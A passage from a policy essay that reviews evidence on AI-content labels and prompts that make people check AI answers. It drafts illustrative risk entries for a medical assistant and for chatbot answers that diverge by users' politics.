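| Measure | What somebody has to judge | What the measure leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated images | Whether AI made or substantially changed the image | Whether the claim beside it is true |
| Citing sources | Whether the cited passage supports the answer | Whether the source is reliable |
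| Stating uncertainty | Whether answers given as 80% certain are right about 80% of the time | Whether to act on the answer |
| Testing whether users catch errors | Whether users notice mistakes that testers planted | How much to rely on the system |
| Limiting design that exploits attachment | Whether a feature pressures people who want to leave | Whether to have an AI friend |

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that systems used for important decisions show the exact passages behind an answer and their dates, point out where sources conflict, and decline to answer when the evidence is weak. They also suggest that users justify important decisions in their own words. They don't test these proposals, and they warn that a citation can lend authority to a conclusion the source doesn't support. A framework should therefore require someone to check whether a sample of citations supports the answers,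 since counting citations would reward a chatbot for adding irrelevant links.

Neutral measures don't settle the legal dispute either. FIRE argues that compulsory disclosures raise constitutional problems, and Coleman's testimony applies this argument to watermarks, labels and risk assessments. In September 2026 a federal judge found that a Montana law on political adverts was probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The law allowed negative adverts made with AI but required campaigns to add disclaimers.

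### Do labels on AI content work?

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a trial with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. They judged 24 social media posts, half with AI-generated images and half making false claims. Some participants saw labels on the AI images, and a control group saw none.

Labels helped slightly with false posts that had AI images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true posts with AI images, and more likely to believe false posts with real photographs. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false, although the difference only just reached statistical significance.

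Probably far fewer than half of the posts in real feeds are false, so the loss of belief in true posts could matter more there than it did in the trial. Even so, about three-quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels on texts about a policy made readers consider the texts less accurate but didn't significantly change support for the policy. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people were trusted less for disclosing their use of AI, whether or not disclosure was compulsory.

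LeeYouk also describes research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels about how content was made with warnings that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing those posts. Free-speech advocates have more reason to fear the warnings, though, because a platform must decide what is misleading before adding one.

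Labels are also often missing. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They identified 43 deepfakes among posts on sensitive subjects, and the platforms had labelled only 14 (33%) of them. They also uploaded AI content that still carried standard hidden markers of its origin, and the platforms labelled 61% of it. If people take a missing label as a sign of truth, labelling some fakes could make the unlabelled ones more convincing.

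Deciding what to label also required judgment. Three of the paper's authors classified the posts using detailed European Commission guidelines, but still found deciding what counts as a "deepfake" highly subjective, particularly for videos that mix real and generated material.

### Do prompts make people check answers?

A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts people before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, such steps reduce overreliance on AI in individual decisions more reliably than explanations do. In five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

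Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing step failed to reduce the influence of AI on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps were least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need help most.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, participants either identified assumptions behind the plan, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither. Those who identified assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often and those who considered changes accepted them most often, but neither group differed significantly from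 people who had no prompt.

Participants found the prompt about changes more helpful than the assumptions prompt, although it did worse. A developer that chose prompts based on user preference could therefore pick the wrong one. Even the assumptions prompt may not be useful, because the study's adjusted analysis conflicts with its raw results and links that prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt.

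There is less evidence about limits on emotional design. Colder chatbots would probably reduce attachment, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives no sign that this would improve users' emotional or social health. *AI Watchdog* found no tests of forcing steps against manipulative design in long conversations.

### A draft entry for a medical assistant

Lists of safeguards often omit the risk each one addresses. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 safeguards from 13 documents, four of which didn't link their safeguards to any risk. People also used terms such as "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, for different actions. A usable entry therefore has to specify the harm, how to measure it, what result is too high, who must act and what they must do.

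The following draft is for a hypothetical assistant that tells hospital doctors whether a photographed mole looks cancerous. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Definition | A doctor accepts a wrong suggestion about whether a mole is cancerous |
| Indicator | Every six months, 40 doctors each assess 25 old photographs of moles with known biopsy results; the assistant gives a wrong suggestion on five of them |
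| Threshold | Doctors accept more than 10% of the wrong suggestions |
| Responsible party | The hospital runs the test and decides whether to keep using the assistant; the developer must change the design |
| Response | Within 30 days, the developer hides each suggestion until the doctor has recorded an opinion, and the hospital repeats the test; the hospital stops using the assistant if doctors make more mistakes with it than without it |

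Suppose the doctors accept 30 of the 200 wrong suggestions, or 15%, which is over the threshold. Other doctors assess the same photographs without AI and misjudge 5% of them, so the assistant accounts for about 10 of the 15 percentage points. The test has to be fairly large. If doctors accepted three of 20 wrong suggestions, the result would also be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

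The hospital also has to count the correct suggestions that doctors reject. Suppose the assistant is wrong about 2% of the 10,000 moles the hospital assesses each year, and doctors reject 2% of its correct suggestions. The next table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Total mistakes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the assistant | – | – | 500 |
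| Doctors with the assistant | 15% of 200 = 30 | 2% of 9,800 = 196 | 226 |
| With the assistant and a forcing step that makes doctors more sceptical | 10% of 200 = 20 | 3% of 9,800 = 294 | 314 |

In this example, the forcing step reduces overreliance to the threshold but causes 88 more mistakes a year. Switching the assistant off would be even worse. The threshold should therefore trigger a redesign and a new test, and the hospital should keep the redesign only if total mistakes fall. A fuller entry would also give more weight to a missed cancer than to an unnecessary biopsy.

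The test may understate the problem, because the assistant is wrong in one in five test cases but only one in 50 real cases, and people are worse at spotting rare errors.

This entry largely avoids both objections. A biopsy shows whether the assistant was right, and the patient bears most of the harm, so the rule doesn't protect doctors from their own choices. Someone who uses a similar app at home is making their own choice, but a framework could still require the developer to test whether users catch the app's errors and to publish the results, without limiting what adults may ask.

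### Where an entry for consensus reality breaks down

The first difficulty is defining the harm, because nobody has established how many facts groups need to share. EU law is similarly vague. The research centre CMPF points out that the Digital Services Act doesn't explicitly define systemic risk. The AI Act's definition includes negative effects on "society as a whole", and Calvet-Bademunt asks whether a chatbot that writes material promoting a protest would count as a systemic risk.

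For an indicator, researchers could ask supporters of two parties 20 factual questions every year and compare their answers. But the choice of questions could decide which side looks misinformed. One party's supporters might do worse on questions about nuclear power, and the other's on questions about climate change. Measuring only whether the groups agree would avoid ruling on truth, but a country whose government controlled the news might then score very well, and chatbots that repeated official propaganda to everyone would improve its score.

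Such a survey doesn't provide a threshold either. The hospital can calculate the number of missed cancers from a rate of accepted errors, but if the average gap between the two groups' answers grew from 20 to 26 percentage points, nobody would know how to calculate the resulting damage to a democracy.

Naming a responsible party would be equally hard, since politicians, broadcasters, social media and several companies' chatbots could all have contributed to the harm. If the framework made all of them responsible, each could wait for the others to act.

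A regulator could respond by ordering chatbots to correct whichever group was wrong. Barthold and Calvet-Bademunt fear regulators having this power. Such an order could also deepen the division if the corrected group concluded that chatbots served its opponents.

A narrower entry would work better. A developer could ask its chatbot 500 factual questions twice, once with the conversation history of a left-wing user and once with that of a right-wing user. Reviewers would count the pairs of answers that contradict each other. They wouldn't have to decide which answer was true, because two contradictory answers can't both be true. If 15 pairs contradicted each other, the rate would be 3%. A framework could require the developer to find the cause and repeat the test whenever the rate exceeded 1%.

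This test would catch a chatbot that told two neighbours incompatible things about the same debate, but not one that gave everybody the same false answer or told each neighbour only the true facts that suited their side. Reviewers could also count the facts that appear in only one of the two answers, but some differences are useful, since a farmer and a nurse asking about the same budget may need different details. To tell useful selection from harmful, reviewers would have to decide which facts every voter ought to hear.
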